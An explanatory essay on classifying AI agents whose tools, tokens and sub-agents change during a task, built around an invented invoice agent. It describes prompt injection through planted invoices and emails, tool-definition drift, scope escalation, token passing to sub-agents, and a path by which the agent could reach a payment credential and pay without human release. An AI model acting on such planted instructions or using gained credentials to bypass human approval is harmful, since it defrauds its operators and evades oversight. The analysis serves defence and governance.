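# One-time risk classification of AI agents whose permissions change during a task

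## What does a one-time approval of an AI agent cover?

Static classification means giving an AI system a risk class once, before anyone uses it, and keeping that class until someone formally reopens it. Companies classify software this way when they buy or deploy it, and the European Union's AI Act attaches legal duties to such classes. The class determines how much testing, supervision and paperwork a system needs. Many of the systems now coming up for review are AI agents, which are AI models in software that lets them plan and carry out multi-step tasks with tools. An agent can acquire new tools, passwords and helpers after the review, sometimes during a task. Whether a single approval can still govern such a system depends first on what the approval covered.

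### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent also has a program that turns some of this text into operations on other systems. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how that program works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final answer or a request to call a tool with particular arguments, such as a command to run. If it requests a call, the program carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model returns an answer. A single user request can involve hundreds of tool calls.

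A tool here is any function or service that the agent can call, such as a mail client, a database or a code interpreter. An action is one concrete operation with its arguments, such as sending a given file to a given address. An agent asked to deal with the morning's invoices might search a mailbox, open an attachment, look up the matching order and draft a payment, without anyone having specified that sequence in advance. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) define an agent partly by the fact that a language model determines the actions, their order and their number at runtime, while the agent is carrying out the task. They have seen routes ranging from a handful of steps to thousands, and the same agent can take different routes through the same task on different days. Because the route can vary, a tester can sample what an agent does but has no single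 sequence of actions to verify.

The list of tools is also part of the model's input. In Codex, it includes OpenAI's own tools and any the user has connected, and outside tool servers can change what they offer during a conversation. Bolin raises this as a performance problem, because a changed list can force the system to redo computation it had stored. It also matters to someone who approved the agent based on its tool list, because the agent may now have tools they did not review.

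A tool call can fail, because most services first check for a credential, which is a key, token or password that proves its holder has permission to do something. A credential works for whoever holds it. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that a thief with an agent's token can carry out sensitive operations under the agent's name.

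An agent's capability is what the model can do if nothing stops it, and its permissions are what the surrounding systems allow it to do. Security engineers sometimes use "capability" to mean a grant of access, but the word does not have that sense here. An agent can have a lot of one and little of the other. A very able model cannot leak a document by mail if it has no way to send mail, and a crude script can empty an account if it is allowed to release payments.

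Permissions can also allow more than is apparent from a list of them. For example, an office clerk with the key to a drawer can open the safe if the safe key is in that drawer, even if the clerk is not listed as having a safe key. An agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about with its current permissions, including what it can obtain by using them.

Some agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to do part of a task. Each sub-agent runs its own loop, with its own prompt and sequence of actions. Delegation means passing some or all of one's permissions to another agent or program.

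Outsiders can also exploit the loop, because whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as the user's instructions. A stranger who controls a web page, an email or an attachment can plant instructions there to redirect the agent. This is called prompt injection. The agencies give the example of a phishing email whose text induces a mail-monitoring agent to download malware.

### What the reviewer examines and what the class decides

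A review before purchase or deployment relies on a description of the system: its model and version, its intended use, its tools, the data it will read and its safeguards. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a more detailed version of this list in November 2026, in a framework for "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. The framework's sixteen components begin with the system's purpose and the actions the bank allows it to take, and also cover data, vendors, testing, documentation, cybersecurity and monitoring. The framework guides examiners and does not bind banks. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) points out in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* that it establishes no supervisory expectations for them.

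The organisation uses this description to assign the agent a class, which determines the organisation's duties. The OCC suggests that as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow, a bank may need tighter limits on the agent's autonomy, stronger controls, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and better preparation for breakdowns. A low class allows the organisation to skip some tests and leave the agent unmonitored, so few people are watching an agent that no longer fits its low class.

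The OCC does not want examiners to judge an agent's risk by how sophisticated its technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. A competent reviewer therefore already considers what the agent is permitted to do, as well as the model. But a review of permissions covers only those the agent had on the day of the review.

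### The premise behind a lasting class

Reviewers who give a system a lasting risk class assume, usually without saying so, that whatever made it risky or safe on the day of the review will stay the same, or will change only through an event that someone notices. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) read the EU AI Act as tacitly resting on a similar assumption, that people can draw a boundary around a system at deployment and that its risk profile stays relatively stable afterwards. They think this assumption is workable for many conventional systems but brittle for agents.

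Every system changes, but a one-time risk classification can remain valid through many changes if each important one goes through a checkpoint, such as a new contract or a software release, where a person can ask whether the classification still fits. The classification misleads people when an important change happens without such a checkpoint.

The premise mostly holds for credit scoring. A credit-scoring model takes a fixed set of facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and payment history, and estimates how likely that person is to repay. It calls no tools. Staff have to rebuild it before it can use a new kind of data, and that change is hard to miss. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, suits this sort of system well. The bank generally validates a model before first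 using it. It then sets the level of oversight by the model's materiality, which combines its purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. One measure of exposure is the size of the loan portfolio.

Even here, the regulators do not treat approval as final. They describe continued monitoring for changes in products, clients, data and markets, and further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application. If a bank considers a model immaterial, they suggest watching for conditions that could make it material. The premise mostly holds because the typical changes are manageable. The mix of borrowers or the economy changes, usually over months, and analysts can detect the change by comparing predicted repayments with actual ones. Misuse is the weak spot, because a sound model can still carry high risk if someone applies it to the wrong decision,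 and nothing inside the model will prevent that.

In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from the same guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving." The OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models at the same time, and announced that the three regulators would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC's framework for examiners followed seven months later.

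Much of what determines an agent's risk lies outside the model. Gardhouse and colleagues name the environment in which it operates, the tools it can reach and the permissions people have granted it. All of these can change within seconds. An employee may connect a tool without knowing that this alters an approved system, and in some cases no person is involved. The change may not affect the agent's results either. An agent that has just gained access to a payroll database may go on producing the same correct invoices as before, so monitoring output quality, which works well for a lender, would not detect the change.

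The six cyber agencies illustrate the danger with a hypothetical procurement agent. An organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only when first deploying it. Over time, other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in its workflow, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every step. The access was too broad from the beginning, and a stricter reviewer would have prevented much of the damage. But no first review could have recorded the other agents' reliance, which grew after deployment. The agencies also recommend mechanisms to ensure that agents approved for low-risk tasks "cannot autonomously progress into higher-risk activities", which implies that an agent classified as low-risk may not stay low-risk.

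### The invoice agent

An invented example lets one follow such changes step by step. Neither the company nor the agent exists.

Suppose that a company wants an agent to handle incoming invoices. It gives the agent four permissions:

- to read the mailbox where invoices arrive;
- to read purchase orders;
- to start text-recognition jobs in the company's cloud, which turn scanned invoices into text;
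- to draft payments, which a person then releases.

The reviewer reasonably approves the agent as low risk. Two of its permissions are read-only, and the cloud jobs are routine. A bad draft payment does no harm until a person releases it, so the worst likely outcome is a wasted morning or an error that a careful colleague catches. The low-risk classification depends mainly on a person having to release each payment.

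Some weeks later the agent starts on a batch of invoices, and four things happen before it finishes.

| Event | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|
| A user connects a supplier-portal tool with write access. | The agent can alter records in a system that it previously could not reach. |
| A cloud job arrives with a service account (a login meant for programs) that can read the company's store of secrets. | Through the job, the agent can obtain a payment credential kept in that store. |
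| The agent starts a sub-agent and passes on its own token. | A second agent, which no reviewer has examined, can do whatever the token allows. |
| The agent reads an invoice that contains planted instructions. | No permission changes, but an outsider may now influence how the agent uses the ones it has. |

Only the planted invoice involves an attacker. The user who connected the portal wanted to save time. The reviewer had expressly allowed the agent to start the cloud job, which came with the extra access.

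The damage the planted invoice can do also depends on when it arrives. On the first day, the attacker could have achieved little more than a misleading draft, which a person would still have had to release. When it arrives last, the same invoice reaches an agent that can change supplier records and obtain a credential for making payments. The software still enforces the rule that a person releases every drafted payment, but the agent now has a way to pay without a draft.

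Meanwhile, most of what the reviewer recorded is still accurate. The model and its version are the same, the company still uses the agent for invoices, and the person who releases payments still has that role. An auditor who compared the approval with the running system would find one new entry in the list of tools. The service account belongs to the cloud job and the sub-agent may no longer exist by evening, so neither has to appear on that list.

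The class the agent should have at the end of the task depends on what the class is supposed to measure. Classification by capability is based on what the model could do if nothing stopped it, so the invoice agent would have the same class before and after all four events, since the model never changed. Classification by permission is based on what the surrounding systems let the agent do, so the class would have to be open to revision as soon as the portal tool or the service account appeared. Classification by action applies to each operation when the agent requests it, so reading an invoice and reading the payment credential could be classified differently within the same minute.

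## How do an agent's permissions change during a task?

An agent can become more dangerous during a task in two ways that people often confuse. It can gain new permissions, because it gets access to another tool, credential or resource. Its existing permissions can also become more harmful, because of something it reads or because it combines permitted actions in a new way. An organisation that monitors the agent's list of permissions may notice the first kind of change, but it won't see the second because the list stays the same.

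### Tools that appear or change

Many agent products find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software. The operator of a service, such as a supplier portal, makes it available through an MCP server. The client, which is the agent's own program, requests a list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the tool's arguments. The client passes the entries to the model, which chooses among the tools. If a user connects another server during a task, its tools can join the list the next time the client calls the model.

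Most of the best-known products can add tools this way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025, relying mainly on public information. The index lists 20 of the 30 as supporting MCP, including 12 of the 13 products for business workflows. It doesn't show how often anyone adds a tool mid-task, or how often products use the other routes below. It also can't show how common write access and free choice of tools are among agents in general, because a product needed both to be included. Many tools are available to add. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

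Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current July 2026 specification, a server may change its list of tools over time. The list may also depend on the credential that the client presents, so an agent that obtains a stronger credential may find new tools on a server it was already using. A server that supports change notices should send one when its list changes, but this is only a recommendation, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) rules on subscriptions forbid notices that a client hasn't requested. The notice doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the list again and work out what changed. No person has to see the changes. *Tools* recommends that applications show users which tools the model has and let them refuse a call, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a tool again after its definition changes.

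An agent's own tool call can change its permissions. In an example from the Model Context Protocol toolkit for Python, calling a tool named `enable_reports` makes the server register a second tool and notify its subscribers. This is a natural thing for a developer to write, but it appears to conflict with the specification, which forbids the tool list to vary as a side effect of other requests on the same connection.

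An approved tool can keep its name while its description, its schema or the code behind it changes. The model reads the description, so a new sentence telling it to copy each purchase order to an outside address could redirect the agent as effectively as a planted email. The blog post *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can change descriptions at any time without the user doing anything. A server on the user's own computer changes only when the user installs an update, which gives them a chance to check it, though few do. The MCP specification provides for a notice when the list of available tools changes, but it isn't clear whether a rewritten description counts. If only the server's code changes, the client can't detect it by comparing descriptions or schemas.

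MCP has labels for a tool's behaviour, called annotations, which can mark a tool as read-only, for example. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project notes that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

Surapani and colleagues call all of this tool-set drift. They would require a new approval, or a new limit on permissions, whenever someone adds a tool or changes a schema. They reason that the agent's range of possible actions expands without a software release, so a company that reviews its systems at each release would have nothing to prompt a review.

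### Permissions granted on request

An agent can also ask for more access after a server refuses its request. Suppose the invoice agent holds a portal token that lets it read supplier records, and it tries to update one. The server refuses and names the missing scope, a labelled permission that a token can carry, such as permission to write files. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a client working for a user should then request a new token from the authorization server, the service that issues tokens. This may require the user's consent. If the request succeeds, the client repeats the call.

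Starting with few scopes and adding more as needed fits least privilege, the rule that a program should hold only the permissions its task needs. But when the client requests a new scope, it should also request every scope it requested earlier, so that it doesn't lose access it still needs. The token's permissions therefore tend to grow, and by the end of a long task they may allow much more than the current step requires. The client may also start with broad permissions, because it requests all the scopes the server publishes if the server doesn't specify which ones are needed at first.

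Servers can at least keep a good record of permissions added this way. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises them to log each request for more access, including the scopes the client asked for and the ones it got. The same document lists silently changing what a scope means as a mistake. Such a change would make the log unreliable, because the token would look the same as before but allow something new.

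Many agent programs ask a person to approve sensitive calls and offer an "always allow" button. Clicking it stores a rule that lets matching calls run without asking again. For example, an agent that needed approval to update a supplier record can now update one without it. The scope of the new permission depends on the rule. A rule that names only the tool covers every later set of arguments, and may still apply after the tool's definition changes. Surapani and colleagues observe that frequent requests tire people into granting broad remembered approvals. But when a program rarely asks, old permissions stay in force after the reason for them has gone.

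Sometimes the person using the agent makes no decision about its permissions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a feature that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, after which users get it at their first login through their groups. An approver can find the administrator's decision in one place, whereas an "always allow" rule may be stored in one employee's settings.

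### Access that the agent finds or creates

Agents that read files and command output sometimes find a password or key. Either works for whoever holds it, so the agent's effective authority grows as soon as the credential enters its prompt. Nobody granted this access, so there is no grant to log. If the agent uses the credential, the service records a normal login under the owner's name.

An agent can gain access through the resources it creates. For example, a cloud job usually runs under a service account so that it can fetch the files it needs. Code inside the job can get that account's credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which has a fixed network address. Model Context Protocol guidance warns that such addresses often expose access credentials, keys and other secrets. Whoever starts the job may specify only what it should run and let a default setting determine the account.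 The job can then have more access than its creator asked for, or than its creator has.

How much this helps the agent depends on how much control it has over the job. An agent that can only send a scanned page to a fixed text-recognition program can't easily misuse the service account. But if the agent can choose the commands the job runs, it can use the account as its own, unless the company withholds new resources until someone has checked what came with them.

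An agent with a code interpreter can also write a program, save it and call it later as if it were a tool. The program normally runs with the interpreter's permissions, so it adds no new ones. But it may combine ten operations that a reviewer would have wanted to see separately into a single command called `tidy_invoices`, and a check that looks only at the names and arguments of tool calls will miss those operations. The program may also gain permissions if somebody else runs it. If the agent leaves a script in a shared folder, the script runs with the access of whichever colleague or scheduled job starts it, perhaps long after the task is over.

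### Passing permissions to a sub-agent

The easiest way to give a sub-agent permissions is to pass it the parent agent's token. The sub-agent can then do everything the token allows for as long as the token is valid.

Suppose the invoice agent uses a sub-agent to help compare ten invoices with their purchase orders. The invoice agent's own token may cover the mailbox, the purchase orders, the cloud jobs and the payment drafts for the rest of the day. The sub-agent needs only to read purchase orders, for perhaps ten minutes. If it had the full token and obeyed a planted instruction, it could start a cloud job or draft a payment. A token limited to reading purchase orders for those ten minutes would allow neither, though the sub-agent could still use it to look up orders it had no reason to read.

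A company can obtain the narrower token through OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to accounts. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define the procedure:

1. The parent's program sends its present token to the authorization server. It can add a second token that identifies the sub-agent, and it can name the service and the scopes that the sub-agent needs.
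2. The authorization server checks the tokens and, in most set-ups, the identity of the program making the request. It then applies the organisation's policy.
3. If the request passes, the server issues a new token, usually with a stated lifetime. In the worked example, the new token suits a single back-end service and expires after one minute.
4. The sub-agent presents the new token to that service.

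Token exchange can narrow an agent's permissions but doesn't guarantee it. The request doesn't have to name scopes, and local policy decides what the new token covers. The parent's token remains valid, and revoking it later doesn't necessarily revoke the new one. Anyone who steals the new token may also be able to use it, though for less time and with less access than the parent's token would give.

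A token exchange can use either impersonation or delegation. Under impersonation, the service cannot distinguish the sub-agent from the party it acts for. Under delegation, the token can name both, so the log can show that a sub-agent acted and on whose behalf. An approver would want delegation, but McGuinness (2026), in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications provide building blocks without a consistent way to represent these relationships across different kinds of token.

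MCP servers must reject tokens that belong to another service, and must not forward them. This protects the logs, where a request might otherwise appear to come from the wrong program. It does little to stop a sub-agent from using its parent's token with the service that token belongs to.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that recording a chain of delegation is not enough and that infrastructure outside the model should narrow permissions at every hop. Muruaga represents a scope as four sets: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and prohibited combinations of actions X. When a parent with scope 1 starts a sub-agent whose role has scope 2, the sub-agent receives

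(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The sub-agent gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both its own scope and its parent's, and it inherits the prohibitions from both. If the sub-agent's role includes releasing payments but the invoice agent can only draft them, the sub-agent cannot release them either. Muruaga also gives each chain a budget for the damage it could do, and proves that the resources within an agent's reach never expand from one hop to the next, as long as each sub-agent inherits the amount its parent has already used. The proof covers only authority passed down the chain, so it doesn't cover a payment key that a sub-agent finds in a file, or what an outside service lets that key do.

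### When the list stays the same

A program can be tricked into using its permissions for someone who doesn't have them, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose a reporting program has permission to write to every folder in a company, and a user without access to payroll asks it to save a report over a payroll file. If the program checks only its own permissions, it will overwrite the file.

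An attacker may also gain access through consent the user gave earlier. Model Context Protocol guidance describes an attack on MCP servers that connect many clients to one outside service and use the same identity for all of them. When a user first approves access, the outside service stores a cookie recording the approval. An attacker then registers their own client and sends the user a link. When the user opens it, the outside service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a code to the MCP server, which then sends a code of its own to the attacker. The attacker can exchange this second code for a token and use the outside service as if they were the user. To prevent this, the MCP server must ask the user for consent separately for each client.

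An agent may act on a request hidden in the material it is processing. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the sub-agent calls the payment tool with a valid credential. The payment service can verify who is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

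*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) distinguishes the most an agent may ever do under its delegation, D, from what it should be able to do at a given moment, E(t), which must always stay within D. When an agent takes in malicious content, its credentials remain valid and D stays the same, but E(t) should shrink. E(t) shrinks only if something detects the problem and reports it, which the paper assumes other systems will do.

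Permissions that are acceptable separately can also become dangerous in combination, so the risk of a tool such as email search depends on what else the agent has. The programmer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can read private data, takes in content from strangers and can send information out. A stranger can plant an instruction that makes such an agent fetch the data and send it away. The Model Context Protocol post recounts a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code. It concludes that risk depends on the whole session, because users routinely mix tools from several servers.

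If permissions are too coarse, an agent can also change how it uses them without exceeding them. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical trading agent cleared for small retail trades that moves on to institutional trades worth millions, all within its original permissions. A limit on the trade amount would have helped here. It is harder to see what limit would stop an assistant from combining someone's calendar, location, email and contacts to infer a fact about their private life that none of these sources contains. Surapani and colleagues compare this problem to inference attacks on databases.

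### Where the invoice agent's events belong

Connecting the supplier portal adds to the agent's list of permissions and completes the trifecta. The mailbox already contained text from strangers and the purchase orders were already private, but the agent's only outlet was a draft payment that a person would check. Now it can write to a system that suppliers presumably read. A reviewer who asked only whether the portal tool was safe on its own would miss this combination.

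The cloud job increases what the agent can reach without adding to the agent's own permissions. If the agent then copies the payment credential out of the store, the agent itself has a new credential, which it keeps after the job ends.

Starting the sub-agent gives a second program the first one's access, though the two together have no more permissions than the first had alone. If the token covers starting cloud jobs, the sub-agent may be able to reach the secrets by the same path. The planted invoice makes whichever agent reads it a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its permissions, without changing the permissions themselves.

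These changes leave very different traces.

| Change | Does the agent's list grow? | What an approver could find |
|---|---|---|
| Someone connects a new tool | Yes | A new entry in the tool list |
| An approved tool gets a new definition | No | A difference, if someone kept the old version |
| Only the code behind a tool changes | No | Nothing on the client's side |
| The agent obtains an extra scope | Yes | An entry at the server that issued the token, if it keeps a log |
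| A user clicks "always allow" | No, but a check disappears | A stored rule, perhaps on one computer |
| The agent finds a credential | Not on paper | A normal login in the owner's name |
| A cloud job arrives with its own account | Not on paper | The job and its account in the cloud's log |
| A sub-agent gets the full token | No, but it has a second holder | Activity in the parent's name |
| A sub-agent gets a token by exchange | No, but a second program gets part of it | The exchange and, under delegation, both names |
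| The agent writes its own tool | Usually not | A file, if it survives |
| The agent reads planted instructions | No | The text, if someone saved the prompt |

Even where a record exists, it may not reach the person who approved the agent. The tool list is in the agent's program, the scopes are at the authorization server, and the service account is in the cloud's log, where somebody has to connect the job with the agent that started it. Linking these systems could bring the records together, and delegation tokens would make the sub-agent visible too. The planted invoice is harder to spot because a saved prompt would contain it among the day's other invoices, with nothing to mark it as an instruction. An approver would probably find it only after a payment had gone wrong.

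## Can a reviewer predict everything an agent could gain access to?

On the day of the approval, a reviewer could have foreseen some of what happened during the invoice agent's task. The cloud may already have had a default account for new jobs, and the agent already had a token that it could pass on. A reviewer might therefore try to work out everything the agent could ever gain access to, and classify that instead of its starting permissions. Computer scientists studied this problem for shared computers in the 1970s. They proved that no method solves it in every case, but found some cases where it is easy.

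### The access matrix

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, describe permissions with a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, which is a person or program that can act. Each column is an object that subjects act on, such as a file. Subjects can also be objects, because one program may control another. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Part of the matrix for the invoice agent's company might look like this:

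| | Mailbox | Purchase orders | Cloud jobs | Payments | Store of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | read | read | start | draft | |
| Cloud job | | | | | read |
| Colleague in accounts | read | read | | release | |

The reviewer approved the first row. The second row belongs to whatever account the cloud gives to a new job.

The matrix changes when a subject runs a command. A command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out a fixed list of steps. Each step adds or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. For example, one command might check that Sam owns a file and then give Joe the right to read it. For an agent, the commands include connecting a tool, starting a cloud job and starting a sub-agent.

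The commands that can change an agent's permissions include answering a permission prompt. Older systems often separate the right to use a permission from the right to grant it. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) points out that in coding agents, the right to answer a prompt implicitly includes the right to change the policy. A reviewer who leaves prompts out of the list of commands will miss every policy change a user makes by choosing "always allow".

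The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not have it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, although many leaks are harmless because shared computers are meant for sharing files. They suggest first removing the subjects trusted with the right, since otherwise an honest owner's ability to share a file would make every system look unsafe. For the invoice agent, a reviewer would leave out the colleague in accounts and check whether "release" could ever appear in the agent's row.

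### Why no general method exists

A question is undecidable if no procedure can give the correct yes or no answer in every case. Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety question is undecidable by showing that an access matrix can simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that can run any program.

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. At each move, its state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol it writes, which state it enters and whether the head moves one cell left or right. Mathematicians already knew that no procedure can correctly predict, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state.

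The imitation works as follows:

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the contents of its cell. If the third cell contains X, the third subject has a right called X over itself.
3. The subject under the head has one more right over itself, named after the machine's current state.
4. Each possible move becomes a command. It tests for the state and the symbol, deletes both, enters the new symbol in the same place and gives the new state to the neighbouring subject.
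5. If the head moves past the last cell used so far, the command also creates a new subject.

The right named after the final state can leak if and only if the Turing machine reaches that state. A procedure that could decide every safety question could therefore also determine whether any given Turing machine finishes, which is impossible.

A reviewer can still look for leaks by trying one sequence of commands after another. This search will eventually find a leak if there is one, but otherwise it may never end, and the reviewer can't stop at any point and declare the system safe. Designing a separate method for each system doesn't solve the problem either, because Harrison and colleagues show that for one fixed set of commands, no procedure gives the right answer for every starting matrix.

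The theorem has held up under later scrutiny. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li corrected two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper and defined several more precise versions of the question. One is whether a particular subject can gain a particular right over a particular object, which is what a reviewer wants to know about the agent and the payments. Tripunitara and Li proved that this version is undecidable too.

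### Cases that a reviewer can decide

The theorem still allows proofs about individual systems. Harrison and colleagues compare it to a known result about the grammars of programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can write a particular grammar and prove that it is unambiguous.

Tripunitara and Li give a short example in which Alice owns a file, and the only command that gives anyone the right to read a file requires the giver to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it, however many new files and subjects Alice creates.

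Restricting the commands can also make the question decidable, for example by letting each command carry out only a single step. A command then can't both create an object and give someone rights over it, so creating lots of objects never helps to cause a leak. This limits the length of the command sequences the reviewer has to check. But real systems rarely fit this restriction, because even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two steps.

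Another restriction is to forbid creating new subjects or objects, which makes the number of possible matrices finite. With five subjects, ten objects and four kinds of right, a matrix has 200 possible entries, each present or absent, so there are 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, possible matrices. Harrison and colleagues prove that this case is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Real computers are finite, so the safety question is always decidable for them in principle, but in the worst case the answer would take far too long to compute.

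Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, found a much faster method for one particular set of rules, known as the take-grant model. It represents permissions as a graph. Each subject or object is a point, and an arrow from one point to another carries the rights that the first has over the second. There are four rules:

- Take: a subject with the right "take" over a second point can copy any right which that point has.
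- Grant: a subject with the right "grant" over a second point can give it any right the subject has.
- Create: a subject can create a new point and have rights over it.
- Remove: a subject can give up rights over a point.

The time needed to answer the safety question grows in proportion to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new points. Rights pass only along "take" and "grant" arrows. In the simplest case, every point is a subject and all of them cooperate. A subject can then gain a right exactly when a chain of these arrows, pointing in either direction, connects it to a subject that has the right. A new point starts out connected only to its creator, so it can't link two parts of the graph that were separate before. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes later models used to explore the boundary between this case and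 the undecidable one.

The speed comes from leaving things out. The rules can't express that a person must approve a step first, or that a result requires two permissions together. A subject that can take from a point can take everything that point has. The basic model also tracks rights but not information, so it would treat reading a document and repeating its contents as harmless. This is a serious gap for agents, which can use any payment key they read. A reviewer using such a graph should treat the right to read a credential as the right to take whatever the credential allows.

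### What the invoice agent can reach on the first day

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) uses a calculation that accounts for results that require two things together. The reviewer starts with the set of things the agent has, adds everything whose requirements are all in the set, and repeats this until a round adds nothing new. The final set is called the closure. The number of rounds can't exceed the number of things on the list of what an agent could have, and a computer can do the calculation quickly. The calculation treats everything the agent obtains as permanent, so it may overstate what the agent has at any one moment.

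Two assumptions are necessary to apply this to the invoice agent. On the day of the review, the cloud's default account for new jobs can already read the store of secrets. The agent can also choose the commands that a job runs. The graph then looks like this:

```
invoice agent      -- reads ------> mailbox
invoice agent      -- reads ------> purchase orders
invoice agent      -- drafts -----> payments
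invoice agent      -- starts -----> cloud job
cloud job          -- runs as ----> service account
service account    -- reads ------> store of secrets
store of secrets   -- contains ---> payment credential
payment credential -- releases ---> payments
```

The calculation takes four rounds, and a fifth to confirm that nothing is left to add.

| Round | What it adds | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Mailbox, purchase orders, payment drafts, cloud jobs | The reviewer approved them |
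| 1 | A job running under the service account | The cloud attaches this account by default |
| 2 | The account's token | Code in the job can request the token, and the agent chooses the code |
| 3 | The payment credential | The account can read the store of secrets |
| 4 | Payments that no person has released | The credential allows them, and the agent already has a connection to the payment service |
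| 5 | Nothing | |

The agent could therefore have obtained the payment credential from the first day. The job that arrived weeks later used a path that already existed, so the low-risk classification was wrong when the reviewer assigned it. The reviewer could have found this path in the cloud's settings, but not in the agent's own list of permissions.

The company can block the path in at least two places. It could let the job run only a fixed text-recognition program, and round 2 would then fail unless a malicious scan could take control of that program. It could also give new jobs an account that can't read the store of secrets. The agent could still obtain the account's token but couldn't use it to get the credential. Either change would make the low-risk class much easier to defend.

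The same calculation covers two of the other three events. The planted invoice adds nothing to the closure, because the calculation already assumes the agent will do anything it can. A sub-agent with the same token adds nothing either, unless it has permissions of its own. But the supplier portal isn't in the graph, so the calculation doesn't cover it.

Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, tested a similar check on a trading application whose AI component must never place an order. The check was a program that traced every path through the code. It caught all eight security holes that Takashita planted, while the existing safeguard, which searched one file for forbidden function names, caught two. On a second application, however, the program at first found only three of the eleven functions that could do something dangerous, because it didn't recognise certain kinds of connection.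 A reviewer with an incomplete graph of an agent's permissions would similarly miss some of what the agent could gain access to.

### Classifying the upper bound

A reviewer can base an agent's risk class on the most harmful thing in its closure, the set of everything it could gain access to. This is an upper bound on what the agent can do, so the reviewer doesn't have to predict what the model will choose to do.

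*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, gives a proof that no verifier can decide, for every agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions whatever input it receives. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, prove that no algorithm can predict in general whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. This second problem becomes decidable if the agent's memory, values and running time are bounded and the class of dangerous programs is itself decidable, but it can still be PSPACE-complete.

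Testing alone is an even worse way to predict what an agent could gain access to. Franco and Gershenson show that a tester who can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible context. If the context held just ten digits, that would take about ten billion tests.

These theorems are about what an agent will try to do. If software outside the model reliably blocks any action the agent has no permission to take, the reviewer doesn't need to know whether the agent will attempt one. They are a good reason to distrust a certificate of good behaviour, but they don't undermine a bound on permissions that the company enforces, for instance with a sandbox.

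Classifying agents by this upper bound puts many harmless agents in a high-risk class. Franco and Gershenson prove that some errors of this kind are unavoidable, because any certification method that never certifies an unsafe agent must also fail to certify some safe ones. An invoice agent that could reach the payment credential but would never use it is one of these safe agents, and it would still be classed as high risk.

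One coding agent that Takashita inventoried had 143 tools, 43 of which were visible at the start of the session. Takashita sorted the tools' effects into ten broad types, from writing a file to contacting a person, and the 43 visible tools already covered all ten. This evidence is thin, since it comes from a single session in which the agent classified its own tools from their descriptions, and it doesn't account for any checks on individual calls. But if other coding agents are similar, a company that classifies by upper bound would put nearly all of them in its highest class. The class would then be little help in deciding which agents need the most supervision.

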